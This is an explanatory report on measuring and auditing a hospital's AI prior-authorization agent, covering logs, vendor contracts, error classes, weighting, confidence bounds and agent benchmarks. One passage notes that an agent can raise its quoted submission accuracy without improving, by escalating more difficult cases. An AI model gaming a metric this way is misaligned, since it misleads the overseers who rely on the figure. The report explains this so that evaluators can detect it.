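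The order did not decide whether the denials were wrong. It gives little guidance on prompts or reasoning text, because nH Predict is a prediction tool, not a language-model agent. But it suggests that a hospital may have to hand over more than the record of one decision. In a similar dispute, a court might require the hospital's plans for the agent, including any forecast of how many staff it would replace.

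A hospital that responds by recording less can't be ordered to produce records it never made, but it risks losing evidence that its staff reviewed a case properly. In a dispute over who made a decision, a record of a physician opening the notes and correcting the agent's proposal would be valuable evidence for the hospital. The agent's written reasoning is more likely to mislead, so the hospital should keep it labelled as model-generated when anyone exports it.

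Routine deletion under a written schedule is generally lawful, but the hospital must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its software therefore needs a way to exempt the records of particular tasks from deletion, including copies in backups and at the vendor.

### Contract terms when the vendor holds the logs

If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the contract largely determines what the hospital can reconstruct. In US litigation, a hospital may have to produce records stored by the vendor if the hospital has a legal right to obtain them.

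A standard privacy contract can lead to the loss of an agent's records. HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any vendor that handles patient data on its behalf. The agreement must require the vendor to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. A vendor that destroys the data could delete the only copy of what the agent read.

The hospital should therefore negotiate terms for the logs. The periods below are suggestions, not legal requirements:

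- The hospital can read the inputs, tool calls, versions and results for all its cases at any time. The vendor supplies anything else it holds within five working days, so that the hospital can meet the 15-day deadline for patients' requests.
- The hospital can export complete records in a documented format, with task numbers and hashes, at a price fixed in the contract. During the HTI-5 consultation, as Legal 500 describes, commenters warned that developers could sell capabilities dropped from certification as premium features.
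- The vendor gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model, prompt or thresholds, or one day's notice after an urgent fix. It keeps the old version available for 90 days so that staff can re-run disputed decisions.
- The vendor suspends deletion of particular records within one working day if the hospital expects a legal claim.
- After termination, the vendor keeps the logs until the hospital confirms in writing that it has a complete and readable export. The vendor then deletes its copies and certifies that it has done so.

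The hospital should test the export while the contract is running. Staff could try to reconstruct one request, such as PA-20817, using only the exported files. They should also compare the number of exported tasks with the hospital's own count of orders, since an export can be readable but incomplete.

Many US hospitals will soon have to amend their privacy contracts and could negotiate the terms for their logs at the same time. The National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026) explains that hospitals must amend qualifying existing agreements to reflect the new privacy rule by 18 January 2028, or sooner if they renew or modify them on or after 19 July 2027. The amendment must be in writing, even if the agreement has a clause that updates it automatically.

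A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get every term it wants from a large EHR vendor. It should then prioritise version identifiers in every record and an export before any deletion, because it can't recreate either afterwards.

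## Turning records into data about a task

Even with complete records, the fictional hospital can't yet calculate how often its agent is right. Each log entry describes a single step, such as opening a note or sending a form, but an error rate is the share of whole tasks that the agent got wrong. Someone has to combine the entries into a table with one row per task, add what happened afterwards, and judge whether the agent decided correctly. A mistake at any of these stages can make the agent look better or worse than it is.

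### One row per request

The table should start from the EHR's list of orders that needed authorization, so that it includes any order the agent missed. Software then uses the task number to attach the agent's reports, the gateway's entries and the portal's receipt to each order. Three attempts to send one form become one row, with the number of attempts in its own column. Cancelled orders and test requests stay in the table, with a code for why the analysis excludes them, so that anyone can check the exclusions.

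The hospital also has to write down which event ends a task, which is easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues define the end of a nursing-facility placement in two different ways. In their pathway specification, the task ends when a facility refuses the patient, but in their outcome specification, it ends only when a facility accepts the patient or staff document another destination. If one facility refuses a patient on Monday and another accepts on Thursday, the two rules give completion times three days apart.

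Four rows from the fictional hospital's table might look like this:

| Task | Agent's decision | Insurer's answer to the agent's submission | Later events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-20817 | Submit | Refused | Staff resubmitted; insurer approved | Wrong rule |
| PA-20818 | Escalate | None | Staff submitted; insurer approved | Escalation justified |
| PA-20819 | Submit | Pending | None yet | Not yet judged |
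| No task | None | None | Clinic noticed the order after nine days | Missed order |

PA-20817 is patient 4417's request for a scan. The insurer approved it on 13 March, but only after staff had resubmitted it. Software that matched answers to requests by patient and type of scan would attach the approval to the agent's earlier submission and wrongly count that submission as a success.

### Which cases belong in the denominator

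The next examples use a later month, June, when the agent makes fewer errors than in the month with the 8% error rate. The EHR lists 1,010 orders that needed authorization. The agent never started a task for 10 of them, escalated 200 and submitted 800. An audit, described below, estimates that 780 of the 800 submissions were right.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a submission right? | 780 of 800 | 97.5% |
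| How often does the agent complete an order correctly by itself? | 780 of 1,010 | 77% |

Both figures are correct, but a vendor will probably quote the higher one. An agent can also raise the higher figure without getting better, by escalating more of the difficult cases.

At each step of an emergency patient's work-up, Decision2Care uses a decision model to give every option a probability, and a separate program applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test when its probability reaches 0.5. The researchers tested it on past records of 546 admissions to one Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* reports an average accuracy of 86.5% over five runs (95% confidence interval 83.6% to 89.2%). A comparison agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on which of three language models it used. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient,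 while the comparison agent took more than 90 seconds.

The researchers then simulated handing over to clinicians every case in which Decision2Care's confidence in its diagnosis was below 0.70. The system kept 269 cases and diagnosed 265 of them correctly, or 98.5%. Across all 546 cases in the same run, it was correct in 475, or 87.0%. A hospital using this threshold would still need clinicians to diagnose about half of its patients. The researchers had also started with 873 admissions and excluded 325 whose notes revealed the diagnosis. The exclusion was justified, but it means the accuracy applies only to patients without such notes.

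Reviewers also need to judge whether each escalation was necessary. Suppose they find that 60 of the 200 escalations in June were unnecessary, because the agent had every document and the criteria were clear. At 20 minutes each, those 60 took up 20 hours of staff time that month, which an error rate for submissions would not show.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many of the agent's errors don't lead to a refusal, so the insurer's answer is an unreliable verdict on the agent's decisions, even though it takes no extra work to collect. The insurer may approve a request for a scan that didn't need approval, or one that says "six weeks" of physiotherapy when the patient has had five.

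Medical researchers also face this problem when they study diagnostic tests. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025) explains that patients with a positive result are more likely than others to have a second, definitive test, which biases estimates of the first test's accuracy. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026) found that this was the most common source of bias in studies of thyroid nodules, because laboratories could generally confirm the diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed.

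*Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), an article on AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, describes a survey in Lesotho in which the estimated share of people with the disease ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysts treated people whose status nobody had verified. It also points out that a screening programme that rarely tests people with negative AI results can't show that those results are safe.

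A related problem is that people's decisions can determine which outcomes are observed. D'Amour (2025) calls this the selective labels problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* and traces it to evaluation data that come from the decision system one hopes to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court.

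The 200 escalated requests have the same gap. Suppose staff sent 150 of them and dropped 50, and insurers refused 15 of the 150. The hospital wants to know how many refusals it would have received if staff had sent all 200. The answer is between 15 (7.5%), if insurers would have approved all 50 dropped requests, and 65 (32.5%), if they would have refused all 50.

To get a single number, the analyst has to assume that the dropped requests resemble the ones that staff sent, which gives 10%. That assumption is doubtful, because a specialist may have dropped a request after the physician said on the phone that the patient no longer needed the scan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases like this, where the person deciding knew something that isn't in the data. It generally derives only partial answers, like the range above, but it gets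 precise estimates by assuming that the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

The hospital can avoid most of this for the agent's own submissions by having reviewers judge a random sample of them, regardless of the insurer's answer. *Beyond overall accuracy* similarly recommends testing a random sample of people with negative AI results and weighting the findings.

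### Outcomes that arrive months later

Suppose that by 15 July insurers have answered 600 of the 800 requests submitted in June, refusing 48 of them. An analyst who counts pending requests as approved gets a refusal rate of 6%, and one who leaves them out gets 8%. By the end of September, insurers have answered all 800 and refused 80, or 10%. They refused 32 of the 200 requests answered after 15 July, or 16%, perhaps because they take longer over doubtful requests.

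The hospital should measure every month's requests at the same age, for example 90 days after submission. If it compares June's requests after two weeks with March's after four months, it will probably see an improvement that isn't real. The table also needs separate codes for "pending" and "unknown", and the date of each outcome. When an appeal succeeds, staff should add the new answer and keep the old one.

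An early answer can also be wrong. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, in which a routine test found only 7 of 23 cases. More than 30% of the people with a high AI score and a negative routine test turned out to have the disease when they had further tests or follow-up. An analyst who had stopped at the routine test would have counted their high scores as false alarms.

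Some patients' outcomes are missing from the records. When the researchers tested Decision2Care's predictions of death on data from Stanford, they counted a patient as alive after 30 days only if the records continued beyond that point. They excluded 35 of 590 patients with a blood clot in the lung because their status was unknown. Excluding them is better than assuming they all survived, though they may differ from the rest.

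### Error and severity classes

Reviewers need a list of error classes before they look at any cases, or they may adjust the definition of an error to fit what they find. The hospital can reuse its codes for overrides, such as "wrong fact" and "wrong rule", to compare what staff caught with what an audit found. It also needs classes for errors that a reviewer in approval mode would never see or might not consider, such as a missed order, a form that the agent reported as sent but the insurer never received, or an unnecessary request or escalation.

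Severity is a separate judgment, because the same class can contain a misspelled name and a lost request for chemotherapy. One possible scale for prior authorization is:

| Severity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect on the insurer's answer or the patient | Misspelled name of the clinic |
| 2 | Extra work for staff, or a delay of less than three days | Missing attachment that staff send the same day |
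| 3 | Longer delay without likely injury | Lost request for a routine scan |
| 4 | Possible serious injury | Lost request for urgent chemotherapy |

Reviewers should rate the severity of both what happened and what could have happened. If staff find the lost chemotherapy request within an hour, the actual severity is 2, but the hospital should investigate the incident as a 4.

The actual severity of an error can be hard to judge without the full record. The error in patient 4417's request delayed it by about a day and made some extra work for staff, so its actual severity is 2. The delay seems to be eight days if one looks only at the submission dates, which were 3 March for the agent and 11 March for the staff. But the new criteria required six weeks of physiotherapy, which the patient completed only on 10 March, so the agent couldn't have sent a valid request before then.

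### Adjudication and agreement

Adjudication means that qualified reviewers judge, after the fact and by written criteria, whether a decision was right. For each case, they should judge whether the decision was right given the information the agent had, and whether it was right given all the facts. The decision for patient 4417 was right in the first sense but wrong in the second, because the agent correctly applied an outdated copy of the criteria. Reviewers should make both judgments before they see the insurer's decision, because people who know that something went wrong tend to find fault with the choice that led to it.

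Two reviewers should judge each case independently, as in blinded second review. Suppose they do this for 200 of June's submissions:

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: right |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 6 | 4 |
| First reviewer: right | 4 | 186 |

They agree on 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. This sounds excellent, but most of it would happen by chance, since each reviewer calls 95% of the cases right. Two people who assigned their verdicts at random in these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

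kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The plain counts may be more useful to a manager. At least one reviewer found an error in 14 cases, and both found one in only 6 of these.

A third reviewer then settles the eight disagreements and finds the agent wrong in two of them, bringing the total to eight errors. The hospital should also keep the original verdicts. Wu and colleagues treat disagreement between adjudicators as evidence that a rule is underspecified. If reviewers disagree over whether a two-week break in physiotherapy restarts the count, the hospital has to clarify the criterion before it can blame the agent for misreading it. Wu and colleagues choose adjudicators who didn't write the rules, and give them extra cases close to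 the agent's confidence threshold, where a small change in the threshold would alter the decision.

Each verdict needs its own documentation. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, under which publishers of health datasets should describe who decided on the labels and how they were generated, and highlight labels with a high risk of bias. One listed risk is the use of a proxy, such as measuring the need for care by its cost. Using an insurer's refusal as a measure of an agent's error carries a similar risk.

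A language model could do some of the judging. The Decision2Care study used Claude Opus 5.5 to score the comparison agent's free-text diagnoses. In a check on Decision2Care's 546 answers, the model agreed with a fixed matching rule every time. But those answers were the titles of standard diagnosis codes, which are much easier to score than a decision to submit a form. A hospital should compare a model's judgments with those of its own reviewers before relying on the model.

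### Why the raw error rate can mislead

In June the agent submitted 700 routine requests and 100 high-risk ones. The hospital audited a random 100 of the routine requests and all the high-risk ones, because errors in those matter most. The 200 audited submissions are therefore not a simple random sample.

| Group | Submitted | Audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors among all submitted |
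|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 14 |
| High-risk | 100 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 6 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 8 | | 20 |

The raw error rate of 4% (8 of 200) overstates the rate for all submissions because high-risk requests make up half of the audit but only an eighth of the submissions. To correct this, the analyst weights each audited case by the number of submissions it represents, which is seven for a routine request and one for a high-risk request. The estimate is then (2 × 7 + 6 × 1) / 800, or 2.5%.

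*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* addresses the same mistake in software that uses records to identify patients with a certain disease. Researchers who check such software often include extra patients with the disease, which makes their accuracy figures wrong unless they adjust for this.

Weighting makes the estimate more sensitive to the routine cases. One more routine error would raise the estimate from 2.5% to 3.4%, but one more high-risk error would raise it only to 2.6%. The hospital therefore needs confidence bounds as well as the estimate. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. By the usual formula, it is about 128 for the hospital's 200 cases.

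More uneven weights can reduce the effective sample size much further. In the Decision2Care study, three intensive-care clinicians reviewed 72 of the system's predictions of death. The researchers deliberately oversampled wrong predictions, which made up 46% of the review but 26% of all cases. After weighting, the effective sample size was 14.6. Two of the sampling groups had no reviewed cases, and weighting cannot correct for that.

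The calculation works only if the hospital knows each case's chance of selection. Requests that reviewers examined because a patient complained have no known chance of selection, so they belong in the investigation of errors but not in the estimate.

### Averages that hide groups

Even a correctly weighted average can hide a group for which the agent works badly. Decision2Care's average of 86.5% across 546 patients includes 99.9% for appendicitis (148 patients), 45.7% for pneumonia (21 patients) and 42.9% for bleeding around the brain (7 patients). A hospital whose patients mostly had pneumonia would get a much lower average from the same system.

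Averages can hide differences between types of error in the same way. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 artificial faults overall and at least 99% in four of the five types, but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites. Wu and colleagues explain that every unaltered case already lacked a required form, so the check often couldn't tell the altered case from the original. The low figure may therefore be due to the test data rather than the check.

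A gap between groups of patients needs the same scrutiny. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) advises researchers to check whether a difference is real or comes from biased labels or from how they selected the cases. Suppose one insurer refuses 15% of the agent's requests and another refuses 7%. The agent may misread the first insurer's criteria, or that insurer may be stricter. If reviewers find that the agent's error rate is the same for both, a stricter insurer is the more likely explanation. For small groups, such as patients who speak a rare language, the hospital can audit every case and weight the results, as it did for high-risk requests.

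### Tracing one wrong diagnosis

Error rates show how often the agent fails, but to fix an error the hospital has to know its cause. Decision2Care's records let the researchers look for causes in the four cases that the system was confident enough to keep but got wrong.

One of these patients had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the system diagnosed acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The record contains the system's leading diagnosis and confidence after each step. Its confidence rose most when an ultrasound report arrived with findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", which the system took as the diagnosis. The record also shows that the system never ordered lipase, a blood test for pancreatitis. When the researchers added the patient's actual lipase result and repeated the diagnosis, the answer stayed the same, but the confidence fell to 0.62 and the system would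 have handed the case to a clinician.

In all four cases, the single imaging report behind the error raised the system's confidence from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. When the researchers removed that type of imaging and repeated the diagnosis, the system got the other three cases right. In one of them, it's debatable whether the original answer was an error. The system diagnosed bleeding that appeared on a scan the day after surgeons removed the patient's gallbladder. The researchers counted this as wrong because the hospital had recorded the inflammation that led to the operation. A human adjudicator might have accepted both answers.

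Removing a report shows whether the diagnosis depended on it, but clinicians still have to judge whether it should have. The method has been tested on only four errors from one hospital. It would be practical for prior authorization, since a language-model agent that takes a minute and a half per run could process the same request 20 times in half an hour.

### Replay and its limits

Replay applies this idea to many cases at once. The hospital runs stored inputs through a new version of the agent and compares the new decisions with the original ones. The replay software has to answer the agent's tool calls from the record and block any call to a real system. Otherwise the hospital would send insurers a second copy of every request.

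Suppose the vendor offers a new version and the hospital replays June's 1,000 tasks:

| | New version submits | New version escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Old version submitted | 782 | 18 |
| Old version escalated | 12 | 188 |

Reviewers can start with the 30 tasks where the decision changed. The 12 new submissions deserve the most attention, because no person would see them under bounded autonomy. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction for rule changes in ClinGuard. A reviewer has to look at every stored transaction that the new rule would block, and a named person has to approve every one it would newly allow. The hospital should also compare the forms in the 782 tasks that both versions submitted, because the new version may have attached different documents.

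Some of the 30 changes may be random. When Decision2Care repeated the same treatment questions with identical information, 73 of 3,875 positive decisions, or about 2%, became negative. The hospital should therefore first replay the old version and compare its decisions with its earlier ones. If 10 decisions change, chance could explain about a third of the 30. Random variation can also hide a small decline. A newer release of Decision2Care's main decision model scored 85.6%, down from 86.5%, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.5 points worse to 0.8 points better.

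Once the vendor retires a model, the hospital can no longer measure how much the old version varied or test what caused one of its errors. It can only compare the new version with the stored decisions, so it should do the repeated runs while the old version is still available. Fixed rules are easier to preserve. ClinGuard's checks give the same verdict for the same input, so a hospital that keeps the exact build can reproduce those verdicts years later.

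Stored data also limit what a new version can do in a replay. The record for patient 4417 contains only the three notes the agent read, out of 41 in the chart. If the new version tries to read a fourth, the replay software can't supply it unless the EHR can reproduce the chart as it was on 3 March. Decision2Care had this problem because it worked from past records. A report existed for 72% of the CT scans it requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and only 15% of the MRI scans. In live care, someone could have done the missing scan, and the diagnosis might have been different.

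Even a change of format can affect the result. Decision2Care's accuracy fell by about two points when the researchers removed reference ranges and abnormal flags from the laboratory values. A hospital that loses such flags when it moves to a new EHR might blame the new version of the agent for the decline. A change in the insurer's criteria has a larger effect because it alters the right answer, so reviewers have to judge old cases again before the hospital replays them under new rules.

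The hospital also shouldn't test the agent on the same cases too often. If staff adjust the prompt until the agent handles all of June's audited requests correctly, they will learn little from that result about how it will handle July's.

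## How much task data is enough to extend autonomy

An estimated 97.5% of June's submissions were right, but that isn't enough to justify letting staff at the fictional hospital stop reading them. A misspelled clinic name and a lost request for chemotherapy each count as one error in that figure. The estimate also comes from only 200 audited cases, so the true error rate could be well above 2.5%. The hospital should write down a rule that deals with both problems before anyone looks at the next set of results.

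### A limit for each severity class

The clinicians and managers responsible for the task first set the highest error rate they would accept in each severity class. The agent may then submit without review only if the upper 95% confidence bound for its error rate is below the limit in every class. This bound is calculated by a method that gives a value at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples. The observed rate is not a safe substitute, because in a small sample it is often lower than the true rate.

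The fictional hospital might choose these limits:

| Severity of error | Worst acceptable rate | Errors a month at that rate, in 800 submissions | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: extra work or a short delay | 5% | 40 | 60 |
| 3: longer delay, injury unlikely | 1% | 8 | 300 |
| 4: possible serious injury | 0.1% | about 1 | 3,000 |

The third column is a useful check on the second, because even a limit of 0.1% would allow nearly ten possible serious injuries a year. Staff should classify errors by the harm they could have caused and, in approval mode, count all errors in the agent's proposals, including those a reviewer corrected.

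### What an error-free sample can prove

The last column follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability p in each case, independently of the other cases. The chance that n cases contain no serious error is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

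For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. If the hospital audits 300 submissions and finds no serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Utah chose a threshold of 250 cases in its prescription-renewal pilot, which would give an upper bound of 1.2% if none contained an error.

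When the sample does contain errors, a larger number replaces the 3:

| Errors found | Number to divide by the sample size | Cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 780 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1,050 |

Suppose the hospital audits a simple random sample of 600 submissions and finds two errors of severity 3 and none of severity 4. The observed rate for severity 3 is 0.33%, a third of the limit, but the upper bound is 6.3/600, or 1.05%, so the agent narrowly fails. For severity 4, even with no errors found, the upper bound is 0.5%, five times the limit.

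A good agent can also fail the test because the sample is small. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit for severity 3, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. With 1,050 cases and up to five errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 57%. The hospital should therefore plan for a larger sample than the minimum unless it expects the agent's error rate to be far below the limit.

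The limit for severity 4 is the hardest to meet. At 200 audited submissions a month, the hospital would need 15 months to collect 3,000, and the vendor would probably change the model before then. Narrowing the task would be more practical. If staff continue to approve requests for chemotherapy and other urgent treatment, the hospital can consider bounded autonomy for routine requests, where a severity 4 error is much less likely. Clinicians should draw up the list of excluded requests, because a delayed "routine" scan can also delay a cancer diagnosis.

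### When 300 cases are worth fewer than 300

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. An agent's cases often meet neither condition.

Errors tend to cluster. Every request that the agent checked against version 6 of the insurer's criteria had the same fault as patient 4417's, so a hundred requests under one insurer's rules may provide little more information than ten. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. For 300 requests, ten from each of 30 physicians, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the effective sample to about 107 and raises the bound on the error rate from 1% to 2.8%. The hospital can't estimate the correlation from a sample without errors, so it has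 to use data from earlier months.

Good results on easy cases can hide poor results on difficult ones. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, and graded each case's difficulty from its structure. Grok 4.6 passed 92.6% of its runs on the nine easiest cases and 29.0% on the 23 hardest. If only ten of the hospital's 300 audited requests are for chemotherapy, and the agent gets all ten right, its error rate on chemotherapy requests could still be as high as 26%. The same applies to requests from patients who speak a rare language.

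The planted-error studies showed that reviewers also miss errors. If the hospital's reviewers find only half of the serious errors, 300 cases in which they found none provide as much information as 150 perfectly reviewed cases, and the upper bound on the serious error rate is 2%.

Repeated checks are a less obvious problem, because each one gives an agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in a sample of 300 cases. If the hospital draws a new sample every month and grants autonomy after the first one without errors, this agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten months. In the example with 600 cases, auditing 30 more without finding an error would bring the bound just below 1%, but extending a sample because it nearly passed counts as a second check. The hospital can fix the number of checks in advance and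 divide the 5% risk among them. With ten checks, each would need about 530 cases without an error.

Finally, the agent may change partway through. If the vendor replaces the model after 200 of the 300 cases, the hospital has only 100 cases for the version it would be authorizing, and the bound is 3%. Replaying stored requests can show where the two versions decide differently, but the first 200 cases still don't count as evidence of how the new version behaves.

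### Comparing the agent with staff

Staff make mistakes too, so the hospital needs a good reason to set the agent's error limit below the staff's own error rate. The two rates are comparable only if staff and the agent handle similar requests. Staff now handle all the escalated requests, which are harder, so comparing the agent with their current error rate would make it look too good. The hospital could instead take a random sample of the requests that the agent would have submitted and have staff prepare them without its help. At 20 minutes each, 400 requests would take about 133 hours of staff time.

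Suppose reviewers who don't know who prepared each request find 16 errors in the staff's 400 requests (4%) and 10 in the agent's 400 (2.5%). Chance could explain the 1.5-percentage-point difference in the agent's favor. The upper 95% bound on how much worse the agent could be is 0.6 points. If the hospital had decided beforehand to accept an error rate up to 1 point higher, it could conclude that the agent is not unacceptably worse than staff, which medical researchers call noninferiority. The hospital would learn little from this comparison about errors of severity 4, which would probably not occur in either group.

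The rule of three is unsuitable for comparing an agent with staff. If staff have made no serious errors in 3,000 cases and the agent has made none in 300, the rule gives upper bounds of 0.1% and 1% on their serious error rates. The agent seems ten times as dangerous, although the only difference is the number of cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule can be incoherent, and that combining several such bounds overstates the risk even more.

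Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, raise a related objection to using a cautious bound in later calculations. After 300 cases without a serious error, a hospital that uses the 1% bound as its forecast would plan for eight serious errors a month. A Bayesian estimate starts with a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the data. If the prior gives every rate equal probability, the estimate is about 2.6 a month. Another standard prior for someone with no information gives half that. Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer a prior based on what people already know, such as results from a similar task.

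This is good advice for weighing the costs and benefits of review. The upper bound is safer for deciding whether an agent may act alone, because a hospital that wants to save money can easily choose an optimistic prior. If the hospital uses a prior anyway, it should write it down before the audit and show how the decision would change without it.

### Errors that staff can find and undo

Two equally common errors can need different limits. If the agent leaves out an attachment and the portal rejects the form at once, staff can resubmit it the same day, but they can't take back records the agent has sent to another patient's insurer. Vasudevan and colleagues cite releasing records to the wrong party and submitting an appeal as examples of actions an agent can't reverse.

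How long a fault goes unnoticed also matters, because software repeats its mistakes. At the fictional hospital, a fault that affects every request would reach about 36 patients if staff found it after one working day, and about 1,080 if they noticed it only after a wave of refusals six weeks later. An audit done before the fault appeared would not detect it.

The hospital could therefore accept a 1% rate of lost forms if it compares its log with the insurers' lists every evening, and no more than 0.1% if it doesn't. It can also make errors easier to undo by holding routine submissions in a queue for two hours, so that staff can withdraw a faulty batch before it reaches the insurer. Building such a queue may take a few days, whereas collecting enough cases to prove a tenfold lower error rate could take more than a year.

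### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that rarely fails at any single step may still fail often at the whole task. If a request has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the agent will complete about 60% of requests (0.95^10). To complete 99% of requests, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

Real failures aren't fully independent. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 simulated administrative tasks, 60 of them prior authorizations. The tasks had 1,698 subtasks in total, an average of about 13 each. An agent based on GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the subtasks, more than any other agent. If its failures had been independent and every task had 13 subtasks, it would have completed about 9% of the tasks. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, lists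 it at 26.7%, so its failures were probably concentrated in certain tasks. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 36.3%.

An agent may complete a request today and fail on an identical one tomorrow, so researchers measure consistency separately by running each task several times. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run, and pass^3 is the share of tasks that an agent completes in three out of three runs.

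*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published test of this kind for long health care workflows. It gave agents 75 tasks in a simulator of 20 health care applications, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. A third were prior authorizations from the hospital's side, a third were reviews from the insurer's side, and the rest were care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and plans their care. Once an agent submitted or forwarded a case, it could not go back. The test covered 30 combinations of model and agent software, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and several open-weight models.

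The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of tasks in a single run and 18.7% in all three. On prior authorization alone, GPT-5.5 had the highest single-run score, 29.3%, and completed 16.0% of the tasks every time. Two other benchmarks also report repeated runs. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, in *PhysicianBench*, tested agents on tasks in a simulated EHR, and BABA-Bench includes newer models:

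| Benchmark | Model | Success in a single run | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 12.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 27.7% |
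| Vasudevan and colleagues | Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 38.3% |

Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 have the same single-run score, but Grok completed 18 of the 47 cases on every run, while Claude completed only 13. That difference could be due to chance, but a hospital that saw one successful demonstration of each model could not have compared their consistency.

An agent with a 28% chance of success on every task would complete only about 2% of them three times in a row, but Chen and colleagues measured 18.7%. This means the agent can do some tasks reliably, but many it can't. A hospital can look for the reliable ones by replaying each of a few hundred stored requests several times. Requests on which the agent's decisions differ between runs are good candidates for escalation.

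### Newer models and the limits of benchmarks

Scores have risen since Chen and colleagues published theirs. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) ran the same 75 tasks with Claude Opus 5 and reached 54.7% overall and 72% on prior authorization. They added instructions to the prompts, including a description of what a finished case requires, derived from each case's policy and published standards. With the older Claude Opus 4.8, a general procedure raised the prior-authorization score from 24% to 40%, and these case-specific descriptions raised it to 68%. Johnson and Naimi call their findings exploratory because each domain has only 25 tasks. They ran each task once, so their results don't show whether the newer model is more consistent.

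The evidence on the newest models has a similar gap. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but keeps only one scored attempt per task. Steel.dev reports that Anthropic measured 51.9% on HealthAdminBench for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran each task once in its own version of the test and cautions against comparing the result with the published scores.

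An agent's setup can matter as much as its model. Steel.dev reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 14.8% to 51.9% when it received a structured description of the screen instead of a picture. When Chen and colleagues had a different language model judge the best agent's work, its score also changed, falling from 28.0% to 21.8%. Evidence about an agent therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and scoring, and a hospital can't transfer it to another product that uses the same model.

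A more basic limitation is that benchmark designers choose difficult tasks. *HealthAgentBench* discarded every category in which all the agents passed all the tasks. Chen and colleagues selected long cases and did not measure how well people do on the full set. A score of 28% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would get 72% of a hospital's ordinary requests wrong.

Benchmarks are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a hospital should test for. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all 25 prior authorizations in one session, its score fell from 29.3% to 8.0%. The model submitted no requests, so the cases it passed presumably needed no submission. A hospital that tests its agent on one request at a time could miss this problem.

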